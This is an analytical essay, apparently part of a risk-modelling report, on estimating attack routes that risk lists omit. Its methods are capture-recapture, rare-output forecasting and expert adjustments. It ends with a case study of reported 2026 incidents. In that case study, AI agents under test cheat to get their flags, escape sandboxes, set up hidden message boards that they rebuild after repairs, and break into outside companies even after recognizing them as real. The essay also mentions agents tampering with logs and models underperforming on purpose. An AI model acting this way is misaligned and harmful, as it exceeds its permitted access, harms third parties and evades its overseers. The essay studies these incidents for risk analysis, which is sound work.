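Engineers also use the rate of discovery to decide when to stop testing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of ending a campaign when it covers fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. Such a rule shows when one search is finding little that is new, but a different fuzzer, or an attacker with a different idea, may still find plenty.

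### Two teams and the overlap between them

A second method estimates the *number* of routes left. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For routes, two red teams search the same system separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ routes, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If the first team finds 20 routes and the second finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total N is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The second team found half of the first team's routes, so the formula assumes that it found half of all routes. Together the teams found 25, which leaves an estimated 5 unfound. Chapman's variant, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 29.5 and also works when the teams find no routes in common.

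This estimate assumes that a route found by one team is no easier for the other team to find. Suppose there are really 60 routes, but 30 are of kinds that neither team thinks to look for. The teams could still find the same routes with the same overlap, and the formula would still give 30, but they would have missed 35 routes instead of 5. Teams with similar training tend to produce this error, and two teams that use the same AI model are likely to be worse.

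The opposite error, an overestimate, happens when teams avoid each other's work. If they had agreed to search different parts of the system and found only 5 routes in common, the estimate would be 60. Clerical mistakes can also inflate the estimate. If the teams described two shared routes so differently that nobody noticed the match, m would be 8 and the estimate 37.5.

False alarms also inflate the estimated total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out a simple case in which one team's list is complete and correct. If that list has 30 routes, and 5 of the other team's 15 reports are wrong, the formula gives 30 × 15 / 10 = 45 instead of 30.

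Software engineers have used the method since Eick and colleagues treated the defects that each inspector found as a "catch". According to the same paper, they applied it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs but did not know the true number of defects, so their study could show that the method was workable but not that its answers were right.

Researchers have begun to use capture-recapture on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying it to incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions, treating each log as a catch. It cites VSAT, a capture-recapture method for estimating the completeness of a language model's security audits of web applications. It also cites a study titled *LLM agents can easily tamper with their own traces*. Such tampering would break the method, because an agent hiding an action has reason to remove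 it from every log. The remaining entries would then agree so well that the estimate of missing actions would be close to zero, even though the agent had hidden some.

### Forecasts from a language model's rare outputs

Testers of language models have an advantage over other testers because they can measure near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous query may still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it, and testers can often calculate that chance from the model's internal probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability* and finds that the highest values in a set of queries grow predictably with the size of the set.

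Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. In an invented example, the best query in 100 produces a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the best in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, so −log Q(n) has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the best query in 10,000 would produce a dangerous answer about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer whose 1,000 test queries produced no dangerous answer could then expect one soon after release.

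Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to as many as 90,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, forecasts for the single most effective query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

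This is good evidence that small tests can predict what happens when many more people ask the same *sort* of question. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and limit the misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt. The 100,000 queries about a substance all came from one prompt. Someone who invents a new way of phrasing requests is drawing from a different distribution, and the fitted line may not apply to it.

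*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a related forecast and has the same limitation. It paraphrases each of 309 queries 25 times and uses 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to predict the risk from the other 70%. For example, if 0.1% of queries have a risk above some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one in 1,000 queries is 63%. The predictions were reliable, but the queries used to make them came from the same set as the queries used to test them.

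Other researchers apply the species formulas to repeated samples of a model's answers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model could state but has not yet stated, since a fixed set of questions can't reveal them. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) uses only fifteen answers to a question about oil producers and calculates that five more should add about one new meaning. Estimators of the *total* number of meanings overshot this figure. Forecasting the next few samples is less ambitious, but it suits a red team deciding whether to continue.

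### Flaws found and flaws used

Attackers will not necessarily use every route that testers could find, as the 2026 records of software vulnerabilities show. By November 13, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published flaws for the year, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker had 48,150 for the whole of 2025. According to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, VulnCheck says that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. Yet the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4% (1,363 flaws).

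Much of the increase reflects more searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that some of the increase comes from organizations adding old flaws to the records. By mid-November, the count was about 50% above the forecast in that headline, which shows how quickly an extrapolation can fail when search effort changes.

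The 1.4% figure is less reliable than it looks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the flaws newly listed as exploited in a period by all flaws published in that period, so the two groups only partly overlap. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organizations can now register flaws, which raises only the count of published ones. Observers also disagree about which flaws attackers have exploited. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026).

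The number of exploited flaws can also rise sharply while their share of published flaws stays steady. Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and saw little sign that exploitation was keeping pace with publication, though he warned that attackers often take months to catch up. If VulnCheck counted the same way in November, the number rose from about 80 a month in the first half of the year to about 190 a month since then.

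The 1.4% is an average over thousands of flaws, most of which attackers had no reason to want. Multiplying the five unfound routes from the red-team example by 1.4%, and concluding that attackers will probably use none of them, would repeat the random residual error. In November, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a system for medical records. VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies as bait, and Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, counted over 1,000 attacks in 23 days. The attackers used only eight flaws, two of which were already public, and were exploiting five of the eight within a day of registration. If one of the five unfound routes is as useful as the third route in the running example, attackers who find it will use it, regardless of the average.

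Published flaws are also *listed* routes, at least from the day of publication. Garrity comes closest to counting unlisted ones, finding that attackers had exploited 23% of the 495 flaws, or about 116 in six months, on or before the day they became public. This count leaves out any flaws that attackers are still using in secret.

### Substitution, effort, disclosure and evidence

Closing route A changes neither estimate, because both come from a record made before the fix. After the fix, the operators can test again and pay the testers for each working route. The testers then have the same reason as attackers to abandon A and look for other routes, so the new record includes some substitution. Using AI testers makes it affordable to repeat the test often.

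The formulas account for extra effort when it means more trials of the same type. With a missing mass of 1.2%, the chance of finding at least one new kind of route in the next 100 trials is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or 70%. The formulas do not account for attackers who search more cleverly, and adaptive bias shows how large the resulting error can be.

As with the earlier methods, publication can encourage attackers to search and show them where nobody has looked. A missing mass measured before publication is based on testers who were not trying to avoid the published record, so it may not apply to attackers who are.

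The main strength of these methods is that their estimates can be checked against evidence. Suppose two teams' results imply that 5 of 30 routes remain unfound. A third team that finds 12 routes should then find about two new ones. If it finds six new ones, the first two teams probably shared a blind spot. This check only compares testers with other testers, but real break-ins allow a comparison with attackers. Suppose the test results imply that 5% of successful attacks will use routes the testers did not find, and investigators find that 8 of 20 break-ins did. If the 5% estimate were correct, eight or more would occur only about three times in a million. This comparison is fair only for break-ins that happened before defenders fixed the routes the testers found, because after that nearly every successful attack has to use a different route.

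## Completeness adjustments from expert judgment

Defenders can use testing records to learn about the routes that similar testers would find, but somebody has to judge how much risk is still missing. In a *completeness adjustment*, experts make that judgment openly by reviewing a finished risk estimate and deciding how much to add for whatever it leaves out.

### Three ways to ask

Analysts can ask for the share of total risk that the model omits. If the listed risk is L and experts put the omitted share at s, the adjusted total is

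L / (1 − s)

In the three-route example, the operators know only routes A and B and estimate a risk of 2% per attempt. An omitted share of 50% doubles this to 4%. The actual risk, with 30% of attackers using the unlisted route, is 7.4%, so the correct omitted share is 73%. At that level, small disagreements about the share change the total a great deal. Experts who say 70%, 80% and 90% may think they roughly agree, but their answers give totals of 6.7%, 10% and 20%.

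Analysts can instead ask an expert for the total risk and subtract the listed part. If the listed routes account for 2% and the expert puts the total between 3% and 8%, the implied estimate of the omitted risk is 1 to 6 percentage points, a much wider range in relative terms. This method works best when the expert has not seen the list, because the 2% figure may pull their answer towards it.

The third option is a safety margin. With a limit of 10% and a margin factor of four, the operators would pass only if their listed estimate were 2.5% or less. They pass with 2%, which is correct in this case because 7.4% is below the limit. A margin is easy to enforce, but someone has to defend the assumption behind the factor of four, which is that the list covers at least a quarter of the risk.

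### How SaferAI questions its experts

SaferAI's risk models rely on a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". As Murray and colleagues describe it, experts first make their own estimates, then discuss them as a group and individually revise them if they wish. The analysts then combine the second-round estimates. Making the first estimates privately keeps a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point.

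For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the range this way is meant to reduce overconfidence. SaferAI also gives the experts practice questions, and experienced forecasters challenge their reasoning during the discussion.

Nine cybersecurity experts completed two rounds for one of the nine scenarios. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues report that the experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. An omitted share cannot exceed 100% either, so experts may seem to agree more about a share than about a total until the formula converts the share into a total.

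Murray and colleagues explain that the ranges express an expert's uncertainty within the bounds of the model. The ranges do not include completeness uncertainty, which concerns attacks that the model leaves out. An expert can be very unsure whether phishing will work and still say nothing about those attacks. A wide range around the final estimate therefore does not show that the estimate allows for them.

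An analyst could use the same protocol to ask about the omitted share, but the list may change between rounds. If an expert mentions a new route during the discussion, the analyst will probably add it to the list. The second-round question then covers fewer routes than the first, so a lower answer may mean only that one route has moved onto the list.

SaferAI tested one of its expert reviewers by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and checked whether an expert notices a wrong entry. An analyst could test whether experts notice a missing entry by removing a well-known attack route and seeing how much risk the experts assign to unlisted routes.

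### Language models as estimators

Because expert time is scarce, SaferAI also tried using language models to make estimates. The model first analyzes how an AI system that can solve a given benchmark task could help an attacker. It then produces an estimate and checks that estimate for over- and underconfidence. SaferAI runs the model with five invented profiles, such as a "red team operator" who focuses on getting past security controls, and averages the five estimates.

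The models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but for quantities, the models often predicted much less help from AI, which lowered their estimates of total risk. The gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The models' estimates also showed less uncertainty than the humans' estimates, especially for highly capable AI systems, where a completeness adjustment probably needs to be largest.

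Five profiles of one model are also less independent than five people. If the model omits a route, changing its job title may not help, and averaging cannot add a route that every answer omits. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models of that period broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. Collecting more answers does not reliably remove bias, as the title of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) indicates. One advantage of models is that an analyst can show them thousands of lists with different entries removed and measure how they respond, which is far more than any group of experts could review.

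### What people miss when it is not on the list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw a "pruned" version that left out three of the named branches.

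If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its whole share to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it:

| Branches removed | "All other", if the full share had moved | "All other", as people judged it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Experienced mechanics did better, but their "other" category still grew by only about half as much as it should have.

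The middle column is based on the judgments of people who saw the full diagram, not on repair records. The experiment therefore shows that judgments depend on what the list includes, but it doesn't show which judgments about cars were right.

Later studies mostly confirm the effect. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: people fail to think of the missing causes, they are unsure which causes belong in which branch, or they trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. The first was the main reason, and the second contributed. For example, someone who sees no branch for the starting system may count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem.

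Ambiguity matters for cyber risk models because their categories are broad. An expert who thinks of an unlisted attack may decide that it roughly fits "exploit of a public-facing application" and leave the omitted share unchanged. This is harmless if the same expert raised the estimate for that entry, but if someone else estimated the entry earlier, neither estimate includes the attack.

Suppose security experts also name only half of the correct share. If they say the operators' model omits 25% of the risk, the adjusted total is 2.7% per attempt. Doubling the share to 50% raises the total to 4%, still far below 7.4%. The mechanics also had an easier task, because they already knew about batteries and ignition systems and only had to remember them. Security experts can't remember a route that nobody has thought of, so a correction based on these experiments is more likely to be too small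 than too large.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation. According to the theory, people judge *descriptions* of events, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support that the person finds for each. Breaking a hypothesis into parts, which the theory calls "unpacking", tends to increase its support. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

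Suppose an expert rates the support for the listed routes at 6 and for "something else" at 2, so the omitted share is 2 / 8, or 25%. The analyst then divides "something else" into attacks through suppliers, by insiders and by other AI agents, and the expert rates the support for each at 1.5. The omitted share rises to 4.5 / 10.5, or 43%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the service.

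Unpacking can therefore counteract the pruning effect. In an experiment with 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. But the method has no natural stopping point, so an analyst who wants a large adjustment can get one by writing a long list. If experts give every item a probability of at least 1%, a list of 100 independent possibilities produces at least a 63% chance that one or more happens, however far-fetched they all are.

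The theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums above and below that. An expert might say that 70% of the risk is on the list and, when asked separately, that 20% is off it. The first answer raises the operators' 2% to 2.9%, and the second raises it to 2.5%. Asking both questions would at least reveal the inconsistency.

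The wording of the question also affects experts' estimates. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability. Asking experts "Of the next 100 successful attacks, how many will use a route not on this list?" is therefore probably better than asking "How likely is an unlisted attack?"

### The price of a finer model

An analyst can reduce the need for an adjustment by asking experts broader questions. SaferAI found that broad judgments can cover methods that a detailed model leaves out. Murray and colleagues still prefer to divide most of the attack into narrow steps, because an expert who estimates one broad quantity has to weigh many factors at once and may do it badly. Narrow steps also match benchmarks better and show which defense would help most.

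Besides losing routes, narrow steps can make estimates inconsistent, because two experts who estimate different parts of an attack may be imagining different attacks. One might assume a slow, careful intruder who usually avoids detection, and the other a fast one who usually gets the data out in time. The product of their probabilities then applies to an intruder who is both careful and fast, and who may not exist. SaferAI limits this problem by keeping the same experts for a whole model.

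The number of steps alone can also change the estimate. If experts never give a step more than a 95% chance of success, the estimated chance of success for an attack with three easy steps is at most 86%, and for the same attack divided into ten steps it is at most 60%. Similarly, adding alternatives to an OR gate raises the estimate. An early study of decomposition, *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, warned that breaking a question up too rigidly can give worse answers than asking it directly.

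An analyst could use both approaches as a check by having one group estimate the probability of the whole attack and another estimate the probabilities of its steps. The difference suggests how much the steps leave out. If the first group says 30% and the steps combine to 22%, missing routes may account for the 8-point difference, or the second group may have been reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Both groups may also have overlooked the same route.

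### Corrections from past surprises

Analysts can also base the adjustment on past errors. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared physicists' published measurements with later, better values and found that the stated error ranges had been too narrow. The physicists had allowed only for the errors they knew about. In 1941, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 16 higher, four times the stated error.

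In records of past estimates, large errors had occurred far more often than a normal distribution predicts. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, therefore proposed using a distribution with thicker tails and widening new error ranges according to the field's past errors.

For example, suppose analysts gave 90% ranges for many quantities, and 30% of the true values later fell outside them instead of 10%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, multiplying the width of each range by 1.6 makes it a true 90% range. If the probability of an error falls only exponentially with its size, the factor is 1.9. Turning the same ranges into true 99% ranges takes factors of 2.5 and 3.8, respectively. The analysts' track record therefore determines the correction for ordinary errors fairly well, but the correction for extreme errors depends on the error distribution,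 which the analyst has to assume.

Attackers benefit from finding the estimates that are wrong, whereas the speed of light does not change in response to a physicist's error range. Suppose a risk model contains ten independent estimates, each with a 15% chance of being too low by a dangerous amount. If the one that matters is picked at random, the risk of a bad surprise is 15%. If attackers can find out which estimates are too low and exploit any of them, the risk is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A correction that assumes random selection is therefore much too small when attackers can choose.

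These records also describe errors in quantities that somebody chose to measure. A better record would show how much past risk estimates rose when analysts added routes they had missed. If red-team exercises had typically tripled the risk estimates for similar services, a factor of three would be a defensible starting point for adjusting the next estimate. AI developers could build such a record by saving each estimate before and after testing, although old factors become less useful as attackers' tools improve.

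### Safety margins in rules and company frameworks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They set criteria for acceptable risk and use these to decide whether to go ahead with a model. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories must quantify a safety margin that accounts for earlier gaps in model evaluations and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

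Those considerations are sensible, because the first is a track record and the second concerns an adversary, but they don't determine how large the margin should be. Two developers with the same evidence could choose margins of 1.5 and 10, and both could say they had considered everything required. A regulator could reduce this freedom by asking each developer to show how its margin would have performed on its own past assessments.

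Murray and colleagues point out that if evaluators fail to elicit a model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every risk estimate based on the results will be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh any other single quantity in the calculation. A developer that adds a small margin to each scenario, assuming that errors will partly cancel out, will therefore have too little margin overall.

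Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable, rather than relying only on margins around the estimates. They argue that the AI industry should do the same, but that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees because they understand too little about how their models work.

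AI companies' own policies contain very little about risks that nobody has identified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on processes for finding unknown risks before release. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process designed to find them.

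The companies did slightly better on monitoring after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for ways of identifying new kinds of risk, and Meta scored 75% for incorporating such discoveries into its assessments. However, Meta's process starts only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, so it may miss a route in which the model contributes a single crucial step.

A low score means that a company's framework lacks a commitment, but the company may still do the work. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues counted only what the frameworks contain. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the version they scored. Still, all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they will accept, and a company cannot keep a margin below a limit it has not set.

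### Experts who judge the list and red-teamers who try to beat it

Domain experts asked about missing routes mostly rely on memory, while red-teamers have to search for them. Searching more directly addresses the main problem Russo and Kolzow identified, which is that people fail to think of what is missing. This is a good reason to expect better adjustments from red-teamers, though it is an inference from experiments about cars.

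The operators could hire ten red-teamers, give each about as much time and money as a typical attacker has, and tell them to get confidential data without using routes A or B. If three find the third route, the operators can estimate f, the share of attackers who use it, at 0.3. They can then attack through that route repeatedly to measure its 20% success rate. Multiplying the two gives the missing 6 percentage points, so no one has to guess how incomplete the list was.

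Because the sample is small, three successes out of ten are consistent at 95% confidence with any f from 7% to 65%, and therefore with an unlisted risk of 1.3% to 13%. The operators can repeat the experiment with more people to narrow this range, whereas ten experts who agree on a share may all be missing the same thing.

Red-teamers who earn a fee for each route may exaggerate how serious their finds are, and those who find nothing may conclude that the system is safe when they have only run out of ideas. Red-teamers may also know less than domain experts about what attackers want and how much damage an attack would do. Once the operators have listed and repaired the third route, they need a new judgment about a fourth. Capture-recapture can help estimate how many routes remain, but not how dangerous they are.

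Red-teamers and domain experts are therefore more useful in sequence. Red-teamers search first and record the resources each attempt took, including failed attempts. Domain experts then use that record to set the adjustment. Few companies seem committed to anything like this. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the companies they assessed scored above 10% on using red-team results to update its risk models.

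### Keeping an adjustment current

An adjustment is a judgment about one list at one time. If experts express it as a multiplier, it has the same weakness as a proportional catch-all. In the search model from the discussion of games, the correct multiplier changes with each repair:

| State of the service | Listed estimate | Total risk | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 2% | 7.4% | 3.7 |
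| Route A fixed | 1% | 7.0% | 7 |
| Both routes fixed | 0.1% | 6.7% | 67 |

If experts correctly chose an adjustment of 3.7 at the start and were not asked again, their adjustment would be wrong by a factor of 18 after both repairs. A fixed number of percentage points would again be more accurate. To pass the test of substitution, analysts would have to ask experts for a new adjustment for each planned repair before deciding whether to make the repair.

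Analysts could use SaferAI's method, in which experts estimate most quantities at about five levels of AI capability. If experts estimated the omitted risk this way, the adjustment would increase as models improve and searching for unlisted routes takes less effort. The estimates at higher levels would be guesses, but a single figure depends on the same guesses without showing them.

If the list of attack routes and the adjustment for unlisted routes will be published, the question put to experts should also include the assumption that attackers have read both. A margin set while the list is secret may be too small once the list is public.

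Analysts can test experts by hiding some known attack routes from them, asking what share of the total risk is missing, and comparing their answers with the share those routes carry. They can then give more weight to the experts who come closest. The test is fair only if the experts do not already know the hidden routes. It also favors people who are good at remembering familiar attacks, who may be no better than others at judging how many unfamiliar ones remain.

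## What the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about scenario lists

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of outside companies. In the preceding months, researchers and developers had published several documents about how AI models might cause harm, so it is possible to check whether any of those documents listed this route.

### The incidents

The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July. The company was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software and retrieve data that proves it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a message board that one agent had set up, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files there in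 five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Most had already got their flag by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got it as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

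OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, which happened in January but went unnoticed until August.

| Claude model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
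| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that it was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to reach a security company's data |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized the company was real |

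All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and the model took unauthorized actions there. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

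### Had anyone listed this route?

Anthropic's risk reports are the easiest to check because they name specific pathways to harm. In February, Anthropic listed eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data, a model that copies itself to an outside server, and sabotage inside other AI developers or governments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, kept six of them and focused on the model's use within Anthropic. Neither list includes an agent that attacks an outside company during a test.

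However, most of the steps appear in the April update. It warned that sandboxes, the isolated computers in which test agents run, might be misconfigured in ways that would let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. It reported that the model occasionally ignored instructions in order to get past technical obstacles, even when this could do damage. It also covered the possibility that instances of the model might find unmonitored ways to communicate, and rated that risk low. OpenAI's test environment already had controls against unauthorized outbound traffic.

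Each of these steps was an unlisted instance of a listed class, but the whole route, from a test environment to an outside victim, was an unlisted class. The listed classes did not include an outside victim, perhaps because a test with only fictional targets may seem low-risk, as Anthropic's July post suggests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that a company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

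A broader category, loss of control, would have included the break-ins. In April, months before the incidents became public, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to consider the model's loss-of-control risk as well as misuse. But the category also covers nearly everything else a misaligned agent might do, so it alone would not have led a developer to check the network settings of a hacking test.

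The categories are broad, which also explains how Anthropic could write in September both that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents and that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. Earlier models had shown this kind of behavior, but the setting and the harm were new.

### Chance or selection

In the Anthropic cases, the sandbox exits were open by accident, so the models did not have to look for a weakness. In this respect, the incidents resemble random residual error. Anthropic first described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which implies that correcting the configuration would remove most of the risk.

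Anthropic later revised its explanation. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. A reckless agent may use whatever exit it finds, so closing one exit removes less of the risk than the first explanation implied.

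Adversarial selection is much clearer at OpenAI. After agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage, the company blocked the paths they had used, removed a shared credential and rebuilt the service, which also erased an earlier message board. These repairs closed the routes OpenAI knew about. The company resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had set up a new board by a different method and regained internet access.

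OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Each of these conditions was common, though the combination may have been rare. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The company had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

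### The forecast of a small share

In December 2025, SaferAI's modelers judged that entirely novel scenarios would probably be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. An AI agent that attacks a company without human direction is a new kind of actor, and the earliest known case came in January 2026.

The break-ins do not refute SaferAI's judgment. SaferAI was modeling economic damage from people who misuse AI, and agents under test were outside that scope. The judgment also concerns a share of total risk, and a few incidents aren't enough to estimate that share. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people using AI caused $1 billion of additional cyber damage in 2026 and that the break-ins cost $20 million to clean up. The break-ins would account for about 2% of the total, which is a small part.

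The incidents help with the zero baseline that SaferAI's modelers faced for new kinds of actor. Modelers can now enter a count of events for AI agents, although it includes only detected break-ins.

### What each method would have needed

#### A catch-all tied to search effort

The April update has a section on "other pathways" that serves as a catch-all but gives no number. It claims that the six pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and mitigations, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". If that means 90%, the omitted risk adds one ninth to the listed risk. Because this addition is proportional to the listed risk, the total is very low whenever the listed risk is very low.

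The break-ins show a weakness in the claim's reasoning. The update had identified recklessness as a risk factor, but it relied on monitoring that mainly covered use inside the company rather than tests by outside partners. The break-ins do not disprove the claim, because it is about risks of very serious harm and none of them caused a catastrophe.

A Bayesian catch-all based on the record of past events would also have started from bad data. Suppose Anthropic had believed that unlisted break-ins happen about 0.1 times a year, using the earlier gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 10. After a year with no known event, the estimate would be 1/11, or about 0.09 a year. Counting one event, as in January, would double the estimate to 0.18, but the record still showed zero events in February.

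The catch-all would have had to rise with the amount of searching to give a useful warning. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products do. The share of agents that took part in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning.

#### A virtual move for the agent

The testers could have foreseen the risk with a game model that included the agent as a player with a virtual move outside the test. The search model predicts that an agent will look for an unlisted route when its task has no legitimate solution and the testers pay for its search.

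OpenAI's figures fit this prediction well. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A given unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is the best real evidence so far for the search condition, though it comes from one incident and mostly from one model. Agents also tend to work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of having no legitimate option.

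The agents' payoffs would have been harder to get right. An analyst who knew how OpenAI's scorer worked would have predicted no attack on Hugging Face, because agents that already had their flags had nothing to gain. The attack makes sense only given the agents' false belief about the scorer. Adversarial risk analysis allows for mistaken beliefs, but the analyst still has to think of the relevant one.

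#### A limit that did not depend on isolation

If every route from a test to an outside company requires an internet connection, the probability of a break-in is at most the probability that an agent gets connected. Developers relied on roughly this limit. It failed at OpenAI because agents found unknown flaws, and at Anthropic because the connection was open from the start. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense.

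Even a small chance that isolation fails matters when there are many test environments. If a developer uses 50, each with an independent 1% chance of being misconfigured, the chance that at least one is misconfigured is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Isolation could offer no protection in the UK institute's case, because the testers had supplied the connection.

Anthropic's broader argument also relied on its models' limited covert capabilities. But Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it did in these incidents. Such a limit helps only if someone looks at the evidence, and evidence of the January break-in was in a transcript for about seven months before anyone found it.

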